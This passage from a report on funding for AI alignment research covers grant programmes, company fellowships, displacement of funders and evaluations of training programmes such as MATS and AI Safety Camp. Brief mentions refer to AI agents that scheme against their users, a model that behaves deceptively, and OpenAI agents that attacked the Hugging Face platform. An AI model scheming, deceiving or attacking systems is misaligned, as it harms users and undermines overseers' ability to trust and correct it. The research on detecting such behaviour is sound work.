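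A one-year grant is also an awkward way to pay for a doctorate. A professor who can't count on a second year has good reason to hire a postdoctoral researcher instead, or to spend the money on a student already in the group. Funding an existing student could help someone like Chad DeChant, the Columbia student who changed topic and whose new adviser had no grant for him, but it does less for someone who hasn't started a doctorate.

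A funding programme can quickly move away from a student's topic. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up Safeguarded AI, now worth £59 million, to build AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. The early theory grants went to people such as Nicola Gambino at the University of Manchester, who is listed in ARIA's *Funded projects*. ARIA has since turned the programme towards cybersecurity and cancelled an £18 million award for machine learning, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. It attributes the change to the rapid progress of AI and has not changed the existing theory contracts.

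The current call funds teams to write critical software and prove mathematically that it is secure. Each team gets £2.5 million to £3.5 million, and the next cut-off is 31 October 2026 (Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*). A doctoral student might join such a team but could hardly apply alone, and most alignment topics would not fit the call.

UKRI also pays for some doctoral centres with a safety theme, including one at the University of York for autonomous systems such as robots and vehicles. These centres pay students ordinary UKRI stipends directly and have the usual limits on international places. Much of their research is about whether a machine is reliable enough to use, which overlaps only partly with alignment.

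In the United States, NSF ran a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which took applications in 2023 and early 2024. Students could work on its grants as research assistants. Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder, supplied $5 million of the planned $20 million.

### Company fellowships and credits

The Anthropic Fellows Program comes closest to replacing a career-transition grant. In September 2026 it was taking applications for a four-month cohort starting in January 2027, and applicants needed no doctorate, publications or machine learning experience (USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026)). They had to be strong Python programmers. The program now has separate tracks for safety, security, economics and policy, and some technical subjects that may have little to do with alignment.

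For its cohorts of May and July 2026, Anthropic offered $3,850 a week, about $15,000 a month for computing, and a mentor from its own staff. The stipend is equivalent to $200,000 a year, more than five times what NSF pays its graduate fellows. Over 17 weeks,

stipend = 17 × $3,850 ≈ $65,000

computing = 4 × $15,000 = $60,000.

Each fellow therefore costs Anthropic about $125,000 before counting the mentor's time. The LTFF gave Brian Porter $60,000 for a whole year.

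OpenAI is running a similar pilot from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, which gives fellows a monthly stipend, computing and mentors. OpenAI puts research ability ahead of credentials but asks for references, and applications closed on 3 May (OpenAI (2026)). Fellows can work in Berkeley at Constellation, an AI safety research centre that Open Philanthropy has supported, so EA money may have helped fund the workplace even though OpenAI pays the stipend.

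OpenAI had funded students before. In December 2023 it announced $10 million in "fast grants" for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Graduate students could apply for a one-year, $150,000 fellowship, half for living costs and half for research. This was more useful to doctoral students than most of what companies offer now, because they could stay at their universities and work with their own supervisors. But there was only one round of grants, so students couldn't plan a five-year doctorate around it.

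Other companies give away computing. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models. The grants are for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The credits could be worth a lot to a student in a badly equipped laboratory, but they don't cover living expenses.

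The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, runs the AI Safety Fund. In one set of awards, the fund gave 11 grantees more than $5 million, an average of over $450,000 each (the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). The grantees included Apollo Research, which is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users, and the California Institute of Technology, for work on detecting biological threats. When the fund began in 2023, its backers also included Jaan Tallinn, who has long given to effective altruism causes.

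### Foundations that are hard to place

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, is the clearest example of a large non-EA foundation in this field. It makes its own grants of up to $5 million and contributes to the Alignment Project. Eric Schmidt also supported OpenAI's fast grants and the AI Safety Fund, so someone who applies to all of these is approaching fewer independent funders than it seems.

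The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is a newer funder. It plans to pay for independent testing, industry standards and basic research on making models safe, under Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders (OpenAI). Although it is legally a foundation, most of its wealth is its stake in the company.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is harder to classify because its aims are close to those of an EA funder, but its fellowship money came from outside EA's usual donors. It has funded doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers working on existential safety since 2021, largely with money from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Successful doctoral applicants could get funding for their whole degree, according to My Research Connect's *Applications Open for 2026 Vitalik Buterin PhD and Postdoctoral Fellowships*.

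The aims matter more for displacement, so FLI belongs with the like-minded funders in the displacement formula. This classification makes no practical difference for now, because FLI is not accepting fellowship applications in autumn 2026 and has not said when they will reopen (the Future of Life Institute's *Fellowships*).

The Cooperative AI Foundation belongs with the effective altruist funders, because its initial $15 million came from a funder with roots in effective altruism. It supports research, including doctoral research, on how AI systems and people can cooperate. Much of this work would look ordinary in an economics or computer science department.

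The table leaves it out, and gives the position in October 2026 for the others.

| Programme | Money | Who applies | Can it pay a student? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (UK-led) | £27m; £50,000 to £1m each | Universities, non-profits, companies | Perhaps, as an employee | Closed; similar round unlikely in 2026 |
| Safeguarded AI (ARIA) | £59m; now £2.5m to £3.5m a team | Cybersecurity teams | Perhaps, as a team member | Open; cut-off 31 October |
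| CIFAR (Canada) | C$27m; recent grants of C$70,000 to C$165,000 a year | Mainly professors | Yes, through a professor | Recent calls closed |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (NSF) | $20m planned | Research institutions | Yes, as an assistant | Last deadline in early 2024 |
| Safety-themed UKRI centres | Ordinary UKRI stipend | Doctoral applicants | Yes | Intake varies by centre |
| Anthropic Fellows | $3,850 a week in mid-2026, plus computing | Individuals | Yes, for four months | Recruiting in September for January |
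| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Monthly stipend, plus computing | Individuals | Yes, for about five months | Under way; applications closed |
| Thinking Machines grants | Up to $50,000 in credits | Researchers using open-weight models | No, computing only | Launched in August 2026 |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $5m to 11 grantees | Mainly organisations and universities | Perhaps, through an institution | Calls for those awards closed |
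| Schmidt Sciences | Up to $5m a grant | Research teams | Perhaps, through an institution | Advertised in March 2026 |
| FLI doctoral fellowship | Support for the whole doctorate | Doctoral students and applicants | Yes | Paused |

A student who wants several years of living costs for theoretical alignment research would find little here to apply to this autumn, but she could look for a professor who already holds one of the grants.

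### Would non-EA money have paid?

The Alignment Project shows why it can be so hard to tell whether other funders would pay for alignment work. Its funders include the British, Canadian and Australian governments, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Schmidt Sciences, as well as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, whose aim of reducing catastrophic risk from AI is close to that of many EA funders.

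Suppose that donors with EA ties supplied £2.7 million of the £27 million, that every project cost £450,000, and that a panel ranked all 60 projects. Without those donors, the programme would have lost its bottom six. A student on the 20th project would still have been funded, but a student on the 57th would not. Yet both students' contracts name the same funder, and the Institute hasn't published a ranking.

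The number of alignment projects the EA money added also depends on whether the donors influenced one another. It added none if the government would otherwise have supplied the missing £2.7 million, but more than six if a company joined because the EA donors had promised money. For NSF's programme, we would also need to know whether the agency would have put up its $15 million without Open Philanthropy's $5 million, and what it would have funded instead.

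OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, paid for additional projects that the Institute had already vetted. At the average cost per project, that is about 12 projects. If OpenAI's account is right, the Institute had good applications that it couldn't afford, and OpenAI's money displaced little funding within the programme. OpenAI doesn't say how many of those teams would have found money elsewhere.

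Co-funding also makes it easy to count money twice, so adding up press releases will overestimate how much is available to students. OpenAI's £5.6 million is part of the £27 million, and both CIFAR and the Alignment Project announced the money for the four Canadian projects.

Some funders try to avoid displacement by asking applicants about it. The UK AI Security Institute wanted its Challenge Fund to support research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". But applicants have the strongest reason to say that their work meets this condition, and someone applying to two funders that both ask may be tempted not to mention the other application. A funder would learn more by asking where else applicants have applied and when they will hear back, then checking with those funders.

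### People and topics the programmes miss

Independent researchers have the most obvious problem, because the UK AI Security Institute's eligibility rules require an organisation, even though the Institute mentions independent researchers when it describes how it sets the size of a grant. An earlier British scheme had a similar rule and also required applicants to be based in the UK, according to *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* (2024). Someone like John Wentworth, whom the LTFF paid directly, would have to persuade a university or non-profit to receive the money for him, which may take longer than writing the application.

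These funders also leave out the smallest grants. The Alignment Project's usual minimum of £50,000 is about $67,000, well above the LTFF's average grant of $42,000 and about nine times a $7,500 student stipend. A government has to check each recipient and monitor each project, which gives it a reason to avoid tiny grants. It could instead give a university money to divide among ten students, but someone at the university would then have to choose them.

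People very early in their careers may struggle to qualify, whatever sum they need. The Alignment Project required the applicant and any collaborators to list their five most relevant research outputs, and an undergraduate is unlikely to have any. Anthropic doesn't ask for publications, so it is more open to newcomers, but its programming requirement would probably exclude a philosopher like Porter at the start of his move into alignment. Anthropic also offered its 2026 stipends only in American, British and Canadian currency, which suggests that people elsewhere would have to move.

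These funders do pay for theory. The Alignment Project funds economics and learning theory, and OpenAI argues that outsiders should do conceptual and "blue-sky" research because companies have no special advantage in it. Most recipients work in a recognised field. An economist at Yale can apply established methods to an unfamiliar problem, and a reviewer can check the mathematics.

A student whose idea belongs to no existing field has a harder time getting funded. The Alignment Project wanted deliverables, a timeline and "clear, tangible outputs", and she may not know what she will be able to prove six months ahead.

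Governments may also have narrower concerns than an alignment funder. Lowey (2025) reported in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that when Canada's programme began, its directors planned to concentrate on current and emerging risks rather than the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The later alignment projects are closer to the concern about survival, so the original focus is a poor guide to what CIFAR would fund today. For example, Linglong Kong at the University of Alberta leads a project on whether corrective training can be trusted to fix a model that behaves deceptively.

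### Does company money shape the research?

A company can affect what people study by choosing the mentors, topics and applicants, even if it never suppresses a paper. Anthropic expects its fellows' projects to fit its own research priorities, so a fellow there is more likely to test a method for monitoring models than to ask whether Anthropic should stop building them. If she hopes for a job afterwards, she may not even suggest the second topic.

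Thinking Machines Lab has a similar interest in its grants. It had recently released open-weight models, and now offers credits for research on making such models safer. This work is useful, but it would be awkward for the company if a researcher it funded concluded that companies should not release open weights at all.

Some also suspect that companies fund outsiders instead of doing the work themselves. OpenAI announced its fellowship hours after *The New Yorker* reported that it had dissolved two safety teams and dropped safety from the most significant activities on its tax filings, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). One of the two, the superalignment team, had run the fast grants of 2023. Companies plan fellowships well in advance, so the timing is weak evidence that the fellowship was a response to the article. The lasting worry is that a company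 can end a pilot programme at least as easily as it can dissolve a team.

Companies can offer things that students need and small grants rarely buy. Anthropic's $15,000 a month for computing would have let the Cambridge students who had about two graphics processors each do much more. A mentor who works with advanced models every day can also tell a fellow when an idea has already been tried and failed. Anthropic reports that over 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts produced papers. That is a high rate for a few months' work, although the fellows were carefully selected and some would have written papers anyway.

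Companies could also give fellows access to their best models, but so far they do this only in part. Anthropic's fellows mainly use public tools and models, and OpenAI's get credits but no access to internal systems. An outsider with enough money could therefore do many of the same experiments, but she couldn't easily buy the mentor or the chance to impress an employer.

The risk is smaller when a company gives money to a programme that somebody else runs. OpenAI says it has no influence over how the Alignment Project selects its grantees. The guidance for applicants allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria, but the Institute wrote that guidance before OpenAI joined. Publishing which funder supported which project would help outsiders check OpenAI's claim.

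Private philanthropy isn't fully independent of the companies either. Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next large increase in philanthropic funding depends on AI companies selling shares to the public. A donor whose wealth is in those shares has an interest in the companies' success. But donors usually don't choose a student's mentor or hire her afterwards, so they have fewer ways to influence her work than an employer does.

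Company influence is a problem for an individual student mainly if it takes her away from something better. A student who would otherwise study alone probably gains from a fellowship even if the company picks the topic. The problem is more serious for the whole field, because everyone may end up working on the same few topics. Private funders can help by paying for research that companies have no reason to want, including studies of whether the companies' safety claims are true.

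### How much of this money replaces small grants?

Small grants overlap most with company-funded places for capable programmers who want to try safety research for a few months. But less is lost when a grant replaces one of these places than when it replaces an ordinary scholarship, because the company will give the place to somebody else who wants to do safety work.

Suppose a programmer asks for $25,000 to live on for four months. She has a 20% chance of a company fellowship, and if she doesn't take it, the place goes to an applicant whose research is worth 90% as much as hers. If her own research is worth 1 with either kind of funding, the private grant adds

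0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98.

Almost none of the grant's value is lost, as long as the company fills a fixed number of places. More would be lost if the company took fewer fellows when good applicants had other money. The grantee would probably learn more in the fellowship, so the funder should let her leave for it and return any unspent money.

Adverse selection is a bigger worry. Anthropic and OpenAI look for people who can carry out AI research, so if both have rejected someone who wants a grant for experimental work, that is a reason for caution. It isn't decisive, because the funder doesn't know how many good applicants they had to reject. A rejection for weak Python skills is very little evidence against someone who wants to work on the theory of goals.

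Small grants can also help people reach the larger programmes. Applications for OpenAI's fellowship closed on 3 May, applicants waited until 25 July for a decision, and the fellowship began on 14 September. Someone without savings might take another job during those four-plus months. A few thousand dollars could let them keep working on safety until the fellowship starts, or could pay for the first project that makes someone a plausible applicant.

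A private funder could also look for projects among the proposals the Alignment Project rejected. The Institute shortlisted 101 teams, helped them improve their proposals, had experts review the proposals, and then turned down 41. It could share the reviews with the funder if the teams agreed. Most of the proposals would be too expensive for a small funder, but paying one student to test a proposal's central idea might cost a tenth as much as the whole project.

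The new government money reaches doctoral students mainly through their professors, so a student whose supervisor has an Alignment Project grant may need only a top-up from private funders. Students without such a supervisor are worse off than they were a year ago, because they could apply to FLI in November 2025 for support throughout their doctorates but can't this November.

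## What happened to people who received grants or training?

Most people who complete an alignment fellowship and answer a survey about it say they now work on alignment. It is much harder to tell how many would be doing so without the fellowship, because funders and organisers almost never publish what happened to the applicants they rejected.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's early grants

In 2021 Nuño Sempere searched online for what had become of the people and projects that the LTFF funded in November 2018 and April 2019. His *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* covers 23 grants worth $803,650 and leaves out five others because of possible conflicts of interest. In his judgement, six grants did better than expected, five did as well as expected, three did less well than hoped and three failed. He found too little information to judge the other six, which had received $287,900, more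 than a third of the money.

Sempere called this a success rate of 30% to 40%, which is closer to the share of money that went to successful grants (41%) than to the share of grants that succeeded (11 of 23, or 48%). If all six grants with unknown outcomes succeeded, the share of grants that succeeded would be 74%. He first assumed that grantees with no online presence had achieved nothing, but when he followed up with some of them, he learned that a few had done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

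The reviewer judged each grant by its own stated purpose, so very different outcomes could count as success. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about alignment, and his average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Vyacheslav Matyuhin received $50,000 for a community centre in Moscow, which was still running events two years later. Only one of the grants paid for upskilling, so the review contains almost no evidence on career-transition grants.

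Sempere didn't estimate what would have happened without the grants. Miles already had a channel and about $12,000 a year from supporters, so he might have made many of the same videos without a grant. Matyuhin said the grant had kept his centre open until 2020, but recipients have an incentive to say so. Grantees who had already done similar work tended to do better. This could be because experienced people use money better, or because the LTFF picked people who would have succeeded anyway.

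Sempere was a little disappointed by the success rate, while one reader thought it was too high and that the fund should have taken more risks. We can't tell from the categories who is right, because a grant that did slightly better than expected counts the same as one that founded a new field.

The fund had no public figures when someone asked what share of its upskilling grantees were doing useful work several years later. A manager replied that informal checks suggested the grants often sped people up, and that the fund hoped to work with outsiders on a fuller evaluation and publish it. An outsider working alone would struggle to repeat Sempere's search on the later grants, because 52 of the grantees covered in Bergal and colleagues' 2023 report had asked the fund not to describe their grants publicly.

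### Counting the people a course brought in

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small research teams with a mentor for a few weeks. Its organisers commissioned Arb Research, a consultancy, to assess the camp. For the assessment, Holton and Yagudin tried to count the researchers who would not have joined the field without it.

The assessors looked up 101 attendees of the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. Of these, 21 first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp project. The assessors then excluded anyone who already had research experience in AI or a related field, since they might have moved into safety on their own. That left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

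Holton and Yagudin also surveyed participants from every camp, and 24 replied, about 10% of the total. Four said the camp had been pivotal, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. If the camp was pivotal for none of the non-respondents, those four are 1.6% of all 249 participants. Holton and Yagudin estimated the share at 5% to 10% and gave that range a 70% chance of being right.

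The organisers planned to spend between $60,000 and $300,000 a year on about 100 participants. The headline cost per new researcher is then

$60,000 ÷ (100 × 5%) = $12,000

$300,000 ÷ (100 × 10%) = $30,000.

This pairs the small budget with the low rate and the large budget with the high rate. The assessment also reports the other two combinations, which give $6,000 and $60,000. At the survey's rate of 1.6%, the cost would be about $37,000 to $187,000.

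Holton and Yagudin compared the camp with the LTFF's upskilling grants, which cost $53,000 on average for a year. They generously assumed that every grant produced a researcher who would not otherwise have joined the field. If only one in five did, each additional researcher would cost $265,000. But the comparison favors the camp, because its $600 to $3,000 a person doesn't cover a year of training, and somebody who decides there to become a researcher may well apply for the $53,000 grant next. Holton and Yagudin acknowledge that the camp and the grants work at different stages of a career.

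Arb's two directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had both attended the camp and had friends in its community. Holton investigated independently, but the directors and the camp's organisers could comment on the report before publication. Leech, by then a doctoral student in AI at Bristol, appears in it as a typical researcher the camp produced. Holton wrote that he had expected to find almost nobody whose career the camp had changed, and was surprised to find several clear examples.

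Because the figure is only eight people out of 101, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. The count also depends on how someone interpreted each CV, which is a bigger weakness. All eight had applied to an AI safety camp, so they were already interested, and people with no research experience can be determined to get some.

BlueDot's figures for its 2022 alignment course come from the people who ran it, then at EA Cambridge. They received 450 applications and offered places to 342 people, at a cost of £440 per student. They judged from the application forms that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. In early 2024 they checked online profiles, sent out a survey and counted 123 working on it more or less full time.

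The organisers say that 85 of the 105 extra people had already wanted to work in AI safety, and that the course helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them. The other 20 had other plans or none, and the organisers believe that most of them would not be in the field without the course. The whole course cost about £150,000, which is £1,400 per person for all 105, or £7,500 per person if only the 20 are counted.

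The true number could be higher or lower than twenty. Someone with no career plan in January 2022 might have found the field anyway, since ChatGPT came out that November and interest in AI grew quickly afterwards. Some of the 85 might also have given up without the course, which would make the number higher. The organisers could have learned more by looking up how many of the 108 people they turned down were working on AI safety in 2024. One of them was therefore too pessimistic in writing that year that you can never know which of people's later steps such a course caused, because they take it when they are already interested.

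### What MATS alumni report

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021 to summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 49% were employed or interning in alignment and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, which gives the published figure of 78%. Only 46% of alumni replied, so the share for all alumni could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the others worked on alignment, to about 90%, if all of them did. The published figure may be too high, because people who have left the field have less reason to reply.

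This is survivorship bias, which arises when the people who dropped out are missing from the data. A few unhappy alumni did reply. One said the programme made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community and slowed their involvement. Another had applied for safety jobs for years, found short-term grants too stressful and was starting to doubt they would add anything.

Self-reports create a second problem, since even honest people can't know what career they would otherwise have had. MATS found that 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Respondents who answer "possibly" are claiming very little, and someone who has just had two months of mentoring and free office space may give a generous answer out of politeness. The questions about timing are more informative. About a tenth said that MATS had brought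 their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

In summer 2023 the stipend was $4,800 a month, and 30% of respondents would have been willing to attend without it, though not all of them could necessarily have afforded to. The other 70% would have wanted at least some payment. People keen enough to attend unpaid may well have found another way into alignment, and their answer suggests that the stipend mattered less to them than the rest of the programme. Among alumni, 82% rated their peers as highly valuable and 72% said the same of their mentors. A grant to study alone covers living costs but doesn't provide peers or mentors.

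MATS sent out another survey in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. A May 2026 review of how MATS selects its fellows, published on a separate website, includes an analysis of 106 of those replies. The review has no named author or publisher, but someone at MATS or working for it presumably wrote it, because it uses private application records and includes advice about the next selection round.

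The analysis should be used with care because its text and table differ. In the text, the share of respondents at AI safety organisations is 50% to 80% or more, depending on the cohort. In the table, it is between 83% and 100%. The table also lists about four fifths of all respondents at leading AI companies, including all 18 from one recent cohort. The categories may overlap, or the table may be wrong. According to the text, alumni credited connections and credentials more often than new skills, but better research or technical skills come first in the table, with 32 mentions against 30 for a stronger CV and 24 for professional connections. The author also warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply and that the results are best read as an upper limit.

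Publication records avoid some of these problems because they include fellows who don't answer surveys. *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, another part of the same review, found that 31 of the 33 tracked fellows in one 2024 cohort had published at least one paper, compared with 12 of 87 in the most recent cohort with data. The earlier cohort had far longer to publish, so the difference isn't evidence that the programme got worse.

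Even if everyone replied, a programme that selects people who are likely to succeed would have successful alumni, whether or not it taught them anything. This selection effect is especially strong for the MATS extension in spring 2024, because MATS chose its 36 fellows once for the main programme and again to stay on for further research. Within five months of finishing, 61% of them were working full time on AI safety.

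### An audit of 17 programmes

In September 2026 a specialist in programme evaluation who was new to AI safety published an audit of 17 talent programmes, including MATS, BlueDot, AI Safety Camp and the Anthropic Fellows Program. She used AI to find the programmes' claimed results, then checked every figure against the original page. None of the 17 had published data on a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort began. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. By her count, at least $70 million had gone into such programmes.

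BlueDot said that a quarter of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, but it didn't define "impactful" or say how many graduates it had counted. LASR Labs said in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security, but it had published no report to support this.

The auditor argued that a programme adds a researcher only if the person would not have got the job without it and the employer would not have found somebody equally good. Surveys of alumni address only the first condition. Checking the second requires asking employers who else they would have hired. The only attempt she found was by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, which reported 15 cases where an employer hired a candidate it had not otherwise been considering.

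MATS replied that its programme mainly aims to get strong people into safety careers faster, though many of its alumni would not have been hired without it. Speed is a reasonable aim, but at the CAIS modellers' discount rate, starting a career a year sooner is worth only about a fifth as much to the field as adding a career that would not otherwise have happened. The auditor pointed out that speed is easy to measure by comparing how long accepted and rejected applicants take to find their first safety job.

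MATS also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never published the results. If so, the largest funder knows much more than the public does. Outsiders still can't tell whether those investigations looked at rejected applicants, who are missing from all the other evidence. MATS added that an outside evaluator would need to understand safety research well, since experts disagree even about whether some well-known techniques have made AI safer. That is a good reason not to trust a simple score for research quality, but it matters less for finding out whether someone has a job in the field.

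The auditor noticed that the best-funded programmes tended to publish the least, and praised AI Safety Camp as the only one to have commissioned and published an outside assessment. MATS replied that the camp did this because it was struggling to raise money, and that well-funded programmes had less reason to do the same. That may well be true, and funders could change it by asking for better evidence before renewing grants.

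Other readers thought the audit took too narrow a view of what programmes do. Employers can treat a place on a competitive programme as evidence that a candidate is good, which saves them time even if they would have hired the same person. Programmes may also introduce people who later start an organisation together. The founder of Apollo Research told MATS in its alumni survey that Apollo would not exist without the programme, and one such case could be worth more than dozens of ordinary placements. Another reader said everyone knew the programmes worked and the money for evaluation should go into improving them. But it is hard to improve a programme without knowing which parts make a difference.

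The audit soon led ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses and was not among the 17, to publish an assessment it had previously used only to apply for funding. The assessment included a response rate and a full cost per outcome, and ML4Good said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

### Following people on both sides of the line

The cheapest useful study would compare the last people a programme accepted with the first people it turned down. If 70% of the first group and 55% of the second were working full time on safety 18 months later, the programme would deserve credit for about 15 percentage points rather than all 70. The auditor suggested this design and measure of success, with publications as a secondary measure. Researchers could find most of the outcomes on public profiles without a survey, but they would need consent or another legal basis to use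 old applications this way.

The comparison is fair only if the two groups were about equally promising when they applied. Some evidence suggests that selectors can't tell such people apart very well. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, an analysis of MATS data, found that application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort, and concluded that ranking people within the top fifth is largely guesswork. The organisers of an introductory fellowship at Yale also reported, in *Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores Were Not Predictive*, that their scores did not predict how participants did.

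But both results come only from people who were accepted. If a programme admits only applicants with high scores, their scores will be too similar to predict much, even if scores separate strong applicants from weak ones across the whole pool. At Yale the organisers interviewed 40 people in summer 2020 and accepted about 15. So the evidence supports comparing applicants near the cutoff, but provides little information about comparing all accepted applicants with all rejected ones.

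Where a programme accepts everyone above a certain score, researchers can use a regression discontinuity. They plot the outcome against the application score, fit a line on each side of the cut-off, and treat any jump between the lines at the cut-off as the programme's effect. The lines account for higher-scoring applicants being slightly better. The method doesn't fit MATS neatly because each mentor ranks their own applicants, so there is no single cut-off. In summer 2026, MATS had about 2,200 applicants, made about 120 offers and put 63 people on a waiting list. Researchers could instead compare those 63 with the 60 or so lowest-ranked people who received offers, counting anyone who later came off the waiting list separately.

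A lottery would give stronger evidence. A funder would accept the clearly strong applicants, reject the clearly weak ones, and draw lots among the rest. Before the grant, winners and losers of the draw should differ only by chance, even in qualities nobody recorded. Malengo, which helps students go to university in Germany, is running a randomised trial of this kind (Malengo 2025). Its early results cover 318 applicants, 157 of them in the treatment group, and it reached 81% of its sample for interviews.

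MATS objected to randomising a whole cohort because its mentors are volunteers who want to work with the strongest people, and because it thinks there are too few years left before very powerful AI to waste any of the mentors' time. Some readers also thought it unfair that the best applicant might be rejected by chance. Both objections are fairly weak against a lottery limited to borderline cases. They are weaker still for small grants, since a stipend doesn't take up mentors' time and the fund would make as many grants as before.

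The main obstacle is the number of people needed. The table shows how many people each group in a lottery would need for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| In the field 18 months later, with and without the grant | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | about 95 |
| 60% and 50% | about 385 |
| 60% and 55% | about 1,530 |

A comparison of one MATS cohort, with only 60 people on each side, would reliably detect only a difference of at least about 25 percentage points, so finding no difference would not show that the programme had failed. A regression discontinuity usually needs several times as many people as a lottery to detect the same difference.

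Aiming to detect a ten-point difference seems sensible, and would take about 770 people in total. No single programme has that many borderline applicants in a year, but several could pool theirs. The LTFF could have made a good start, since it paid 327 grants in 2022 and early 2023 and turned down roughly as many applications after proper consideration, going by the acceptance rate that Bergal and colleagues reported. Only some of these were near the bar. One reader of the audit suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to answer a survey. At that rate, surveying 770 people would cost $38,500, about as much as an average LTFF grant.

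The organisers should publish their definition of success before anyone sees the data. Otherwise they could run the comparison privately and publish it only if the results were favourable. The person who decides whether someone counts as working on safety shouldn't know who received the grant.

Such a study already accounts for the chance that another funder would have paid, because some of the unfunded applicants will find other money and do the same work, which rightly makes the difference between the groups smaller. It leaves out what the other funder does with the money it saves when the applicant does get the grant, so it would still undervalue a grant that displaced money from a like-minded funder.

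Comparing funded and unfunded applicants could also overstate the effect of grants if both groups apply for the same jobs. Suppose 120 borderline applicants, half of them funded, compete for 60 jobs, and employers hire 36 of the funded applicants and 24 of the others. The grants would appear to have produced 12 extra researchers, but 60 people would be working in the field with or without them. To find out how often this happens, evaluators would have to ask employers who their second choice was for each job.

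Several readers worried that a study of borderline applicants would miss most of the value. One of them, who selects people for ML4Good's courses, said that the best three of 15 participants often achieve more than the other 12 combined, and that people near the bottom of the ranking are almost never among those three. The auditor replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both could be right. If so, comparing borderline applicants would be a poor way to judge whether the whole programme should exist, but still a good guide for a donor paying for one more place, because that place goes to a borderline applicant.

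## What do studies of science funding show about an extra grant?

AI safety programmes have published almost nothing about the applicants they rejected, but government science agencies have kept records of theirs for decades, and researchers have used these records to estimate the effect of a grant. In most of these studies, a grant has little effect on how much research people produce, apparently because those who miss out usually continue their work with other funding. It can have a larger effect on whether someone later gets another grant or a permanent job.

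### Comparing people on either side of the line

Several of these studies compare the last applicants an agency funded with the first it turned down, as an evaluator could do for MATS. An agency's next grant would go to someone just below the funding line, so this comparison measures the effect of an extra grant. It is much weaker evidence of what a grant did for the top-ranked applicant.

Agencies don't always follow their rankings, so a good score may only raise the chance of a grant. Researchers can correct for this. Suppose that crossing the line raises an applicant's chance from 20% to 70%, and that people just above it publish half a paper more on average. The line changed the outcome for only half of them, so the effect of a grant is

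0.5 papers ÷ 0.5 = 1 paper.

The correction fails if staff use private knowledge to pick the better borderline applicants, because the winners would then have done better anyway. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding* studies a training fellowship where staff can depart from the reviewers' advice, and warns that the method doesn't suit many science funders. It also reports that the reviewers' recommendations predicted later research success better than the staff's choices did. That is mildly discouraging for funds that rely on a few managers, though these managers often know the field better than an agency's staff would.

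### What losers live on

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, gives established scientists grants to run their laboratories. *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) examined all applications for its standard grant between 1980 and 2000. It estimated that a grant of about $1.7 million led to only one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. Applicants would therefore have published about 14 papers each over the same period without the grant.

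Jacob and Lefgren think this is what we should expect if scientists can turn to other funders when NIH rejects them. But they couldn't see most of that other money, so the cost of an extra paper is uncertain. It was $1.7 million if rejected applicants replaced none of the grant, but $340,000 if they replaced 80% of it, because winners then had only that much more to spend.

An alignment funder needs to know which reading is right before it applies the result to people with no other source of money, because $1.7 million given to them would produce one paper on the first reading and five on the second. NIH can decide whether to make one more grant without knowing, since its applicants have the same alternatives either way.

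The NSF graduate fellowship is a closer parallel to a grant for an alignment student. Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino (2021), in *Training across the academy*, compared 1,836 people who won it between 1995 and 2005 with 1,842 who received an "honorable mention", which comes with no money. NSF publishes both lists but not the scores, so the researchers couldn't compare applicants just above and just below the cutoff. Instead, they matched winners and runners-up on characteristics such as year, field, type of university and earlier publications.

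The table gives their estimates in percentage points. The true effect probably lies within two standard errors of each estimate.

| Outcome | Effect of the fellowship | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the doctorate | +2.5 | 0.9 |
| First job was a postdoctoral post | +5.7 | 1.8 |
| First job was in academic research | +4.3 | 1.9 |
| First job was on the path to a permanent professorship | −1.0 | 1.2 |

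Fellows also published slightly more. Over the ten years after the award, their running total of papers averaged about 0.6 higher. People in the sample published an average of 5.3 papers each over the study's 16 years.

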